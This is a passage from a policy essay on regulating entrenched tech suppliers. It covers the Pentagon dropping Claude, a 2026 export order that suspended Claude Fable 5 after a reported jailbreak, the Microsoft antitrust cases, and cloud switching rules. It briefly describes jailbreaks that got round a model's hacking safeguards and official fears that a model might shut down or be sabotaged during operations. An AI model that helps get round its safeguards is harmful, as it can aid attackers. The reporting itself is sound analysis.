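Companies that sell to the government bore part of the cost. Several of their trade associations told the California court that customers had terminated contracts and that members would have to re-engineer products that relied on Claude. The associations opposed the designation, so they had reason to stress the harm, but a contractor could plausibly have trouble finding every use of Claude in its product. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions about the designation.

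Some of this disruption came from confusion about the order. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers later accepted in court that the designation was much narrower. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, and could even use it as a general tool for writing software for a national security system unless the department separately told them not to. A contractor that read only Hegseth's announcement might have spent a lot of money removing Claude from products the designation did not cover.

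### What users thought of the replacements

Michael, the official in charge of the move, told reporters that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than both. This is the only direct comparison Vincent gives, and it is second-hand. Users may well have preferred the new models, since by then they were newer than the Claude versions they replaced. In March, military users had said that giving up Claude was not so easy, according to an earlier report that Stone links to.

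Vincent also spoke to officials who used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at staff work that had not been through an AI system at least once. Another paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox, rather than the models that replaced Claude. A government version of Claude with the same restrictions might have been just as slow.

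These remarks don't show whether the military ended up with better or worse AI, but they make it unlikely that the removal crippled the military, as one might have feared in February.

Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic. He was worried about quality, because the leading model changes every month or so and a department with only one supplier is stuck with a worse model if that supplier falls behind. The department now plans to use several models. It could have done so in 2024 by duplicating some work, and Hegseth could then have removed Claude much faster.

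### The courts

Anthropic brought two lawsuits because the department had used two laws. In California it challenged the designation made under section 3252, a procurement statute that covers national security systems. In Washington it challenged a parallel designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the appeals court there can review that designation.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's case very weak. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic presented evidence that it could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update.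 Judge Rita Lin noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. She also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. Neither this decision nor her March injunction required the military to keep Claude, and both left the department free to choose other vendors by lawful means. This is partly why the move could continue while Anthropic was winning in California.

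The other reason was the appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges' interference with military procurement during a war. In September it ruled two to one for the department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude integrated in the department's systems was a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation.

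On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. A reversal would affect Anthropic's reputation and future sales, but it would not require the Pentagon to use Claude again.

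The government's win should not give a safety regulator much encouragement. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the department could simply have stopped buying a product that did not meet its needs. Any customer can do that, but a regulator has to order other people to stop using a product, and it usually has to justify the order in peacetime. The legal power in this case also covered only the government's own supply chain, so it could not have removed Claude from a hospital or a bank.

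### A removal aimed at a provider's safety limits

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is good evidence that a large customer can leave an AI provider it depends on. But it is an odd case from which to draw conclusions about safety regulation, because the government used its power against restrictions that the provider considered safety measures.

Easy switching would help the benefits agency stop using a dangerous model, but it also helped Hegseth reject Anthropic's limits. He told the company that other vendors had "never raised" such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day he broke with Anthropic. If a customer can easily replace a provider, the provider's voluntary limits last only as long as the customer accepts them or every competitor insists on the same ones.

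A law that bound all providers would not have this weakness. If Congress had banned a particular use of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could not have avoided the ban by changing suppliers, and the limit would have had the democratic authority that Hegseth said Anthropic's limits lacked. People who agree with the Pentagon that companies should not make these decisions and people who agree with Anthropic about the dangers both have reason to prefer such a law to a contract, though Congress would have to agree on one.

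Hegseth's dispute also shows that governments can act against an AI provider they depend on when they feel strongly enough. This is evidence against the view that lock-in always prevents later action. But it doesn't show whether governments would feel as strongly about a dangerous model that did everything they asked.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had given to only a few organisations because of its hacking ability. The next day someone published what they said was a jailbreak for Fable, a way to get round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, also found a way round them, and their report prompted the government to act.

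At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the directive was reportedly the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips or other hardware.

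The directive did not tell Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Many customers share the same online service, and Stanciuc explains that separating users by nationality was impractical. A company in Chicago with a thousand employees, for example, would have had to tell Anthropic which of them were citizens and stop the others from using its account. The Associated Press had reported the shutdown by 10:29 that evening, about five hours after the directive arrived.

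The provider withdrew the models from all users because it could not apply the restriction to only some of them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a similar future order might disrupt fewer people.

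### Why the shutdown disrupted so little

Fable 5 had been available for three days, so customers had little time to build on it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that customers could still use all of its other models. A company that had moved to Fable on Tuesday could return on Friday night to the Claude model it had used on Monday, with its old prompts and test results. Mythos 5 was harder to replace, but few organisations had it.

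Anthropic called its action a recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Lock-in depends on how many of those people relied on the model, and after three days that number must have been small.

Anthropic objected to the order. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could also find. Before the release, the company, the US and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thinks no provider can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, and it argued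 that if regulators recalled models over them, no company could release a new one.

But a government that suspects a model could help foreign hackers has reason to act before it is certain. A mistaken removal would have done fairly little harm because so little depended on Fable. Waiting six months for better evidence would have made a mistake much more harmful. That doesn't excuse the lack of an explanation, and Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

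The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that everyone regained access to Fable 5, but only government-approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. A few days earlier, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request, before the public could build anything on it.

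The June order is strong evidence that a government can have a closed model switched off quickly, because the provider runs the service and only that one company has to comply. But the order is weak evidence about lock-in, since customers had not yet become dependent on the model and could still use every older one.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In an earlier case, a provider also responded to a restriction by withdrawing its service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it used to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Italy used this temporary loss of service to get changes from a foreign company within a month. OpenAI published more information about its use of data, gave people a way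 to object to it, and asked Italian users to confirm their age, and the service came back on 28 April.

ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, but *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, measured some effects of the ban. It compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people using them to reach ChatGPT.

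The drop may also be less impressive than it looks. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Italians evidently kept programming without ChatGPT. Most had learned to work without it and had done so until a few months before the ban, which will be less true of people who start work now.

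## Operating systems: regulating Windows after it was entrenched

Windows, Microsoft's operating system for personal computers, had been on sale for years when the US government brought its main case against Microsoft in May 1998. (An operating system is the program that runs a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it.) By then, most offices and government departments relied on software written for Windows. In contrast, ChatGPT was four months old when Italy acted against it, and Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic switched it off. American and European authorities spent about fifteen years trying to change how Microsoft designed and sold Windows, but nobody tried to withdraw it. They were mostly protecting competition, not safety, but like a safety regulator dealing with an entrenched AI provider, they needed changes from a company that its customers could not easily leave.

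### Why customers could not leave Windows

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his November 1999 *Findings of Fact* that Microsoft had held more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95 percent in the last couple of years. Its share was still well above 80 percent when Apple's computers were included.

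Someone who wanted to move from Windows to Apple had to buy a new computer, new accessories and new programs, learn to use them, and replace old files. Few people would do all that to avoid paying more for Windows, which was a small part of the price of a PC.

The main obstacle for competitors was what Jackson called the "applications barrier to entry", an example of the indirect network effect that Katz and Shapiro described. Writing a program is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so software companies write first for the system with the most users. They wait for a new system to attract users, who are waiting for it to have programs.

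By Jackson's count, Windows had more than 70,000 applications and Apple's Mac OS had more than 12,000. IBM's OS/2 Warp, which ran on the same PCs as Windows, had about 2,500 at its peak. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to persuade software companies to write for OS/2 Warp and trying to copy part of Windows' interfaces, the points at which programs connect to the system. OS/2 Warp reached 10 percent of the market, and IBM gave up the attempt in 1996. IBM also had to keep selling its competitor's product, because it calculated in 1995 that its PC business would lose between 70 and 90 percent of its sales if it did not install Windows 95.

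The figure of 70,000 is open to question. The Cato Institute's *Microsoft's Illusory Barrier to Entry* checked it against Amazon's catalogue and found at most 1,300 distinct Windows desktop applications, excluding games and educational programs. But the catalogue leaves out programs that companies and government departments commission for themselves, which are often the hardest to replace. IBM's failure is better evidence for the barrier than any count of programs.

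Jackson saw one possible way round it in middleware, which is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers its own interfaces to other programs. Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java were examples. If people could get everything they needed from programs written for middleware, they would no longer care which operating system was underneath. Microsoft had seen this too, and the case centred on its efforts to keep Netscape off people's computers.

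### The American case

Jackson ruled against Microsoft in April 2000. On 7 June he ordered it to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications. He adopted the government's plan almost unchanged and refused to hold a hearing on the evidence for it.

A year later the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) upheld much of the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but cancelled the break-up. The judges rejected some of Jackson's other findings, objected that he had ordered the break-up without a hearing, and found that he had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. The most drastic remedy therefore failed mainly because of how Jackson had handled it, and the court did not cite the number of people who depended on Windows as a reason.

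The case had taken three years, which the judges thought quick for its size, but more than six had passed since the first disputed conduct. They wrote that by the time a court can rule on a technology company, the firms and products have often changed so much that it is hard to know what to order.

The Justice Department then stopped seeking a break-up and settled. The settlement became binding in November 2002, and its terms survive in the *Second Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2009). Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for selling rival software, and had to let them install other browsers and hide its own. It also had to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies could build servers that worked equally well with Windows. Government representatives could inspect Microsoft's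 source code and interview its staff, with help from a technical committee of three outside experts.

Microsoft mostly kept to the bans. Six states and the District of Columbia, which had sued alongside the federal government, knew of no direct breach (California Group, 2007). But they thought Microsoft had already given up most of the banned practices while the case was still in court.

The duty to license protocols went much worse. It began in August 2002, and licensees needed accurate technical documents that Microsoft was slow to produce. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a two-year extension. In 2009 it requested another eighteen months because the documents were still not good enough (*Justice Department Requests Extension of Microsoft Final Judgment*). The duty ended in May 2011. By 2007, 29 companies had licensed the protocols and 13 had shipped a product, but nine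 of the 13 described their products as complements to Microsoft's servers, not competitors.

The authorities disagreed about what they had achieved. The states pointed out that Microsoft's share of PC operating systems was 93 percent in 1991 and 92 percent in 2006, and that its share of server operating systems had risen from 55 to 72 percent in the four years after the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) called the judgment effective and credited it with increasing competition among browsers and helping to make room for cloud computing and mobile devices.

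The disagreement is partly about dates, since smartphones spread mostly after 2007. But the department was evaluating its own work, and it is hard to know how much a judgment about PCs contributed to the iPhone's success. In 2005, when Microsoft's share of browser use had started to fall, the government's lawyer told the court, "[I] wouldn't want to credit the final judgment".

### The European case

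The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, wanted Microsoft to change Windows as well as its contracts. On 24 March, after a five-year investigation, it announced two orders (*Commission concludes on Microsoft investigation, imposes conduct remedies and a fine*, 2004). Microsoft had 120 days to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows, and 90 days to offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player, its music and video player. The Commission also fined Microsoft €497 million. Microsoft appealed in June, and in December the court told it to comply while the appeal was pending.

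Microsoft released the stripped-down version, Windows XP N, in June 2005. *EC-Ordered Edition of Windows XP to Debut this Month* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2005) noted that the 90-day deadline had passed a year earlier and that the two sides had argued over the price and the name. *Windows XP N Stands for 'No Sales'* (Bekker, 2005) reported that Microsoft charged the same for XP N as for ordinary Windows and that no computer maker had adopted it. Microsoft's lawyer told the court in April 2006 that shops had ordered 1,787 copies, compared with about 35 million of ordinary Windows, according to Reuters' *EU hearing opens on Microsoft antitrust challenge*. The lawyer wanted to show that the Commission's order had been pointless, but independent accounts also describe sales as tiny. *The EU Microsoft Antitrust Case* (Economides, 2007) puts them below 1 percent.

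The order to share information led to a longer fight. In 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million because its documents were incomplete. In 2008 it added €899 million because Microsoft had charged unreasonable fees for the documents until October 2007, more than three years after the deadline. Microsoft challenged that fine too, and the court took until 2012 to rule, largely upholding it.

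The order did eventually help the developers of Samba, a free program that lets other servers work with Windows. They got the documents at the end of 2007 for a single payment of €10,000. But by then Microsoft had most of the server market. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, told the European Parliament in 2007 that Microsoft's share had risen from 35 to 40 percent when the investigation began to about 60 percent at the time of the decision, and was now 70 to 75 percent.

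The Commission's second case was about Internet Explorer, the browser Microsoft included with Windows. This time Microsoft offered a remedy, and the Commission made it binding in December 2009. From March 2010, European users who had Internet Explorer as their default browser saw a screen offering a choice of browsers. By November they had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). Some of those people would have changed browser anyway, since Firefox had already been gaining users for years.

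From May 2011, Microsoft left the browser choice screen out of Service Pack 1, an update to Windows 7. About 15 million people did not see the screen over the next fourteen months, and the European Commission established the breach only in July 2012. It fined Microsoft €561 million in March 2013. The law firm Jones Day calculates in its *Antitrust Alert* (2013) that the fine was 1.02 percent of Microsoft's annual turnover, compared with a maximum of 10 percent, and that Microsoft had paid the Commission more than €2.2 billion in a decade.

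### Which orders changed Microsoft's behaviour

| Order | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop punishing computer makers (US) | November 2002 | No known direct breach by 2007 |
| License communication protocols (US) | August 2002 | Documents still inadequate in 2009 |
| Share server information on fair terms (EU) | July 2004 | Unreasonable fees until October 2007 |
| Offer Windows without Media Player (EU) | June 2004 | On sale a year late, with almost no buyers |
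| Show a choice of browsers (EU) | March 2010 | Worked at first, then missing for 14 months |

The bans on particular contract terms were the easiest to enforce, because a computer maker knew when Microsoft was threatening it and could complain to the government. Technical documents were much harder to judge, because nobody outside Microsoft knew everything they ought to contain. A regulator who tells an AI provider to write up its own safety tests will have the same problem. The technical committee helped because its members could examine the software themselves, and the Justice Department later called their work invaluable. The Commission also had an outside expert monitor Microsoft, but the European court ruled in 2007 that it had given this trustee too much power.

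Windows XP N failed because its success depended on millions of buyers choosing it, and they had no reason to. Computer makers could already add another media player to ordinary Windows, so XP N offered them less for the same price. The browser choice screen also relied on users' choices, but it prompted them to choose, and doing so took a minute.

The same difference would matter for a safety fault. Suppose a regulator responded to the leak in the benefits agency's model by making the provider offer a second model without it, at the same price. Each deployer would have to pay for retesting, while most of the benefit would go to the people whose records were at risk, so many deployers would probably keep the model that leaked. An order to repair the model they already use would not depend on deployers choosing to switch, though they may still have to retest.

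None of these orders made many people leave Windows. A competition authority may count that as a failure, but a safety regulator does not need users to leave if the supplier can fix a fault in the product.

### The stolen key

A serious safety failure at Microsoft came to light in June 2023. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it. The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

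Microsoft's email service admits anyone who presents a valid digital token, and Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys. The hackers had one of these keys, so they could forge valid tokens. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft had stopped replacing keys by hand after a large outage that year, and it had not finished building a system to replace them automatically. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a second flaw let it open organisations' accounts too.

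The pause in replacing keys is perhaps the most worrying detail for anyone thinking about dependence. When a billion people rely on a service, an outage embarrasses the supplier immediately, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. The supplier therefore has a reason to put off safety work that might interrupt the service.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. The department's security staff had written an alert that searched a log of who had opened which emails. The log came only with a premium licence, which the department paid for, so customers on cheaper licences could not have run the same search. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers who cannot leave do less monitoring. The State Department depended heavily on Microsoft but monitored anyway, presumably because it had its own secrets to protect.

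Once Microsoft understood the problem, it quickly disabled the key, corrected the flaw and replaced its other keys, all between 24 June and 3 July. These repairs protected every customer without requiring any to switch supplier, as people who prefer a few large providers would predict. However, the same centralisation had allowed one stolen key to open almost any account on the service worldwide.

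The Board concluded that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate" and that the intrusion should never have happened. Other cloud companies, some of them also very large, had protections that Microsoft lacked, so size alone does not explain the failure. The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation and told the Board so in November. Customers relied on the mistaken explanation to judge their own risk for six months, because Microsoft did not correct it until March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly.

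The Board could only make recommendations. It wanted cloud companies to provide basic security logs for free, and suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had improved its security. Microsoft had already begun giving federal agencies more logs at no extra cost. In May 2024 its chief executive told staff to put security ahead of new features, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had identified.

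Federal agencies generally stayed with Microsoft. On the day the Board published its report, the government's cybersecurity agency ordered them to examine emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Microsoft in a separate theft and to change any exposed passwords. They could keep using Microsoft's services. In May, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt objected to a Defense Department plan, apparently made in response to these failures, to move its staff to a more expensive Microsoft licence with more security tools.

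### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A regulator who ordered everyone to stop using Windows at once would cause far worse disruption.

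The crash was so severe because part of CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel can bring down the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed that the software had tried to read memory outside its permitted area. Security companies want their software to run in the kernel because it can monitor more activity there and is harder for attackers to switch off.

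Microsoft blamed the European Commission for the global IT outage. A spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft could not legally close off Windows as Apple had closed off its own system, because in 2009 it had agreed to give security companies the same access to Windows that it had itself (Brussels Signal, *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage*, 2024). The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability & Cybersecurity* (2024) largely took Microsoft's side and argued that public policy had traded security for competition. In its account, Microsoft had built PatchGuard to protect the Windows kernel, then created official ways for outside security products to work around it in order to satisfy the Commission.

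The agreement does seem to have limited what Microsoft could do, but by less than the spokesperson implied. It ruled out the easy solution, in which Microsoft shut everyone else out of the kernel and stayed there itself. But because it required only equal access, Microsoft could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and then made its competitors follow. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities* also mentions an exception for interfaces that would create security risks. The American settlement had a similar exception, which let Microsoft withhold details that would compromise antivirus or encryption systems.

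The easy solution would probably not have been safer either. The outage did not affect computers that used a different company's security software. If everyone had relied on Microsoft's, a similar mistake by Microsoft could have crashed many more. The Cyber Safety Review Board had criticised Microsoft's security three months earlier.

Microsoft has since started on the harder solution, which is to let antivirus and similar products run outside the kernel like ordinary apps. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private test of such a system, to begin the next month. Geller describes the work as an unprecedented collaboration between Microsoft and other security companies. Microsoft did not need to escape the 2009 agreement to begin this work, which suggests that the agreement never made such a change impossible. But it took a worldwide outage to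 make Microsoft start, and the company might have acted sooner if it had been free to exclude its rivals.

The redesign could also strengthen Microsoft. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services*, John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft products, said he could see less need for other companies' products if Windows and Microsoft's own security tools became good enough. A rule against lock-in can therefore create a safety problem, and fixing that problem can restore some of the lock-in. A rule to make AI models interchangeable should specify which parts of a model outsiders may access and who is responsible for any damage they cause.

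### How AI models differ from Windows

The applications barrier has no close equivalent in AI so far. A program written for Windows used thousands of interfaces that no other system had, while a program that uses an AI model mostly sends it text and gets text back. Verint and Tursio had to test and sometimes rewrite their prompts when they changed models, but they did not have to wait for anyone else to act first. Gateways such as OpenRouter already do for models much of what Jackson thought middleware might one day do for operating systems. Coding models can also now do a lot of the rewriting that made adapting a program so expensive in the 1990s.

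This could change if deployers build large collections of agents and tools that work properly with only one provider's models. That provider would then have something like Windows' 70,000 applications, which would be much easier for a regulator to prevent than to undo.

Upgrades were easier for Windows users than they are for AI deployers. Each new version of Windows ran the old programs, so Microsoft could replace the product without making customers start again. An AI deployer may have to retest everything when its provider releases a new model, even if it stays with that provider.

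AI models are also replaced much sooner than operating systems. Windows XP was Microsoft's main PC system for about five years, while developers of models on OpenRouter typically stop serving them after sixteen months. The European dispute over server information lasted eight years from the first decision to the last ruling, long enough for a provider to replace its model six times. An order that named one model would be out of date before the first appeal. A regulator would do better to address the order to the provider and describe the fault, so that the order also covered any later model with the same fault.

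## Cloud computing: rules imposed after customers had moved in

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and ready-made software over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened in 2006 and Microsoft's Azure in 2010, and banks, hospitals and government departments gradually moved much of their work to these services. Few laws dealt specifically with cloud providers until the 2020s. European and British authorities have since written rules to help customers leave. Financial supervisors have also begun to oversee the providers directly, on the assumption that most banks will stay. This oversight is the closest precedent for safety regulation of a supplier that its customers cannot easily replace.

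### What ties a customer to a cloud

The best-known obstacle to leaving is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a cloud. Suppose the benefits agency stores 100 terabytes of records with a provider that charges 8 cents a gigabyte. Moving them all out would cost $8,000, far less than the $700,000 it would cost to change AI models. But if the agency used two clouds and copied that much data between them every month, it would pay $96,000 a year. In this example, the fee discourages multi-homing much more than it discourages leaving.

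Proprietary services are usually a bigger problem. If the agency keeps its records in DynamoDB, a database that Amazon designed, its programs use commands specific to DynamoDB, which the agency has to rewrite and retest before it can move. An agency that rents plain machines and runs an open-source database on them can move more easily, but it has to maintain the database itself. Customers mostly go to the cloud to avoid that kind of work, so the features that attract them also make it harder to leave. Staff who have learned one provider's tools also have to retrain to use another's.

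Many customers also commit to spending a set amount over several years in return for a discount. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted these agreements in their current form because rival providers can still compete profitably for the business. It took a similar view of free credits for new customers, though it thought larger credits could do harm in future. The discounts and credits both resemble the low opening prices that Farrell and Klemperer described.

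Microsoft's software licensing extends some of its old advantage into the cloud. A company that depends on Windows Server can run it on Azure or on a rival cloud, but the rival has to buy the software from Microsoft. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) reports that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for a product than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers cannot use licences they already own on AWS or Google.

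### Britain's investigation

Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the British cloud market for a year and referred it to the CMA in October 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. The CMA published its final decision on 31 July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services that year, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. At that rate, spending would roughly double in the time Ofcom and the CMA took to investigate.

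The CMA concluded that technical and commercial barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch in a year. That could also reflect satisfaction, and many customers praised the quality of their service. But AWS and Microsoft had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, which competitors would normally erode. Large customers often use more than one cloud, but they usually spend most of their money with a single provider, much like the firms on Azure that use several AI models but rely mainly on one.

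The investigation did not itself impose any remedy. It recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA set binding rules for each company. In March 2026 the board decided to accept voluntary steps instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists them in detail:

- Customers who are switching get 180 days to move their data out for free. Microsoft had allowed 60 days and AWS 90.
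- Customers who move only one service also qualify.
- Customers who use several clouds pay no more than the provider's own cost for transfers between them.
- AWS and Microsoft connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

AWS and Microsoft also agreed to write the terms on data transfers into their British contracts, so customers can enforce those terms in court, even though the CMA cannot. Mark Boost, who runs the smaller British cloud provider Civo, nevertheless told ITPro that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact (ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*). He competes with both companies, but the CMA itself wrote that the effect "remains to be seen".

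The CMA checked progress in October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had dropped the fees for leaving and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to build systems that could move between clouds without extra work. In November it sent developers a questionnaire about both problems, with replies due on 3 December (EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026)). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and could still open a formal investigation.

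The CMA is handling the licensing problem separately because Microsoft had made no material progress on it by March. It opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May and proposed strategic market status in October. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. If the CMA confirms the proposal, it will be able to make binding rules about how Microsoft licenses Windows Server to other cloud providers, more than three years after Ofcom's referral.

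### What the EU Data Act requires

The European Union's Data Act includes rules on switching cloud providers. Since 12 September 2025, these have applied to every provider that serves EU customers, whatever its size. Providers must remove contractual and technical obstacles to leaving, help customers move, and keep the service running securely until the move is finished. They must also tell customers which data they can take and in what format.

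The Act also limits how long switching can take. A contract can require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. If that is technically impossible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months instead of 30 days. The customer may also extend the period once to suit its needs. An agency that gave notice on 1 March would therefore usually have left its provider by the end of May, and by 1 December at the latest unless it asked for longer.

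Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge departing customers only what the switch costs the provider. After that date, they cannot charge for switching at all. They can still bill customers who use two clouds at once for the cost of moving data between them, and enforce penalties for ending a contract early. A customer that leaves partway through a three-year, $10 million commitment may therefore take its data for free but still owe a large penalty.

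The Act demands the most from providers whose customers can already switch most easily. A provider of basic servers and storage must take all reasonable measures to help the customer get equivalent results from its new provider. A provider of a more elaborate service, such as a proprietary database, only has to offer open interfaces, follow common standards once they exist, and hand over the data in a form other software can read. This lighter duty is understandable, since nobody can order Google to run Amazon's database, but it leaves the agency to rewrite its programs.

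Providers changed their behaviour by the deadline. In September 2025 Microsoft capped its standard charges for transfers between clouds at cost, in Britain as well as the EU, and AWS published the data formats for its more than 200 services. Both companies and Google had already introduced free transfers for departing customers in early 2024, soon after the Act became law. It is harder to show that customers have benefited much. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that abolishing egress fees has done little for competition and that lawmakers should target the bundling of products instead. The agency's $8,000 bill is some evidence for this view.

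### AWS and Azure as gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The Act has covered cloud computing from the start, but for years no cloud provider became a gatekeeper. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Those thresholds work for a social network, but Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that a cloud provider mostly signs contracts with companies, which makes the individual users behind each contract hard to count.

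The European Commission can also investigate and designate a company that does not meet the thresholds. It opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, told both companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, and designated them on 8 December (The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026)). It found that proprietary features make switching difficult and that heavy investment in AI services is reinforcing customers' dependence.

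AWS and Microsoft have six months, until June 2027, to comply, and risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. They will have to let customers move data continuously and in real time, and may not restrict customers from switching between the software services they use through the cloud. Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's other duties suit cloud computing, and a third investigation is still examining whether the Act is the right tool. KBY Technologies' *EU Digital Markets Act* (2026) relays reports that AWS is preparing a challenge and that Microsoft complains that Google was left out.

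### What a day without AWS cost

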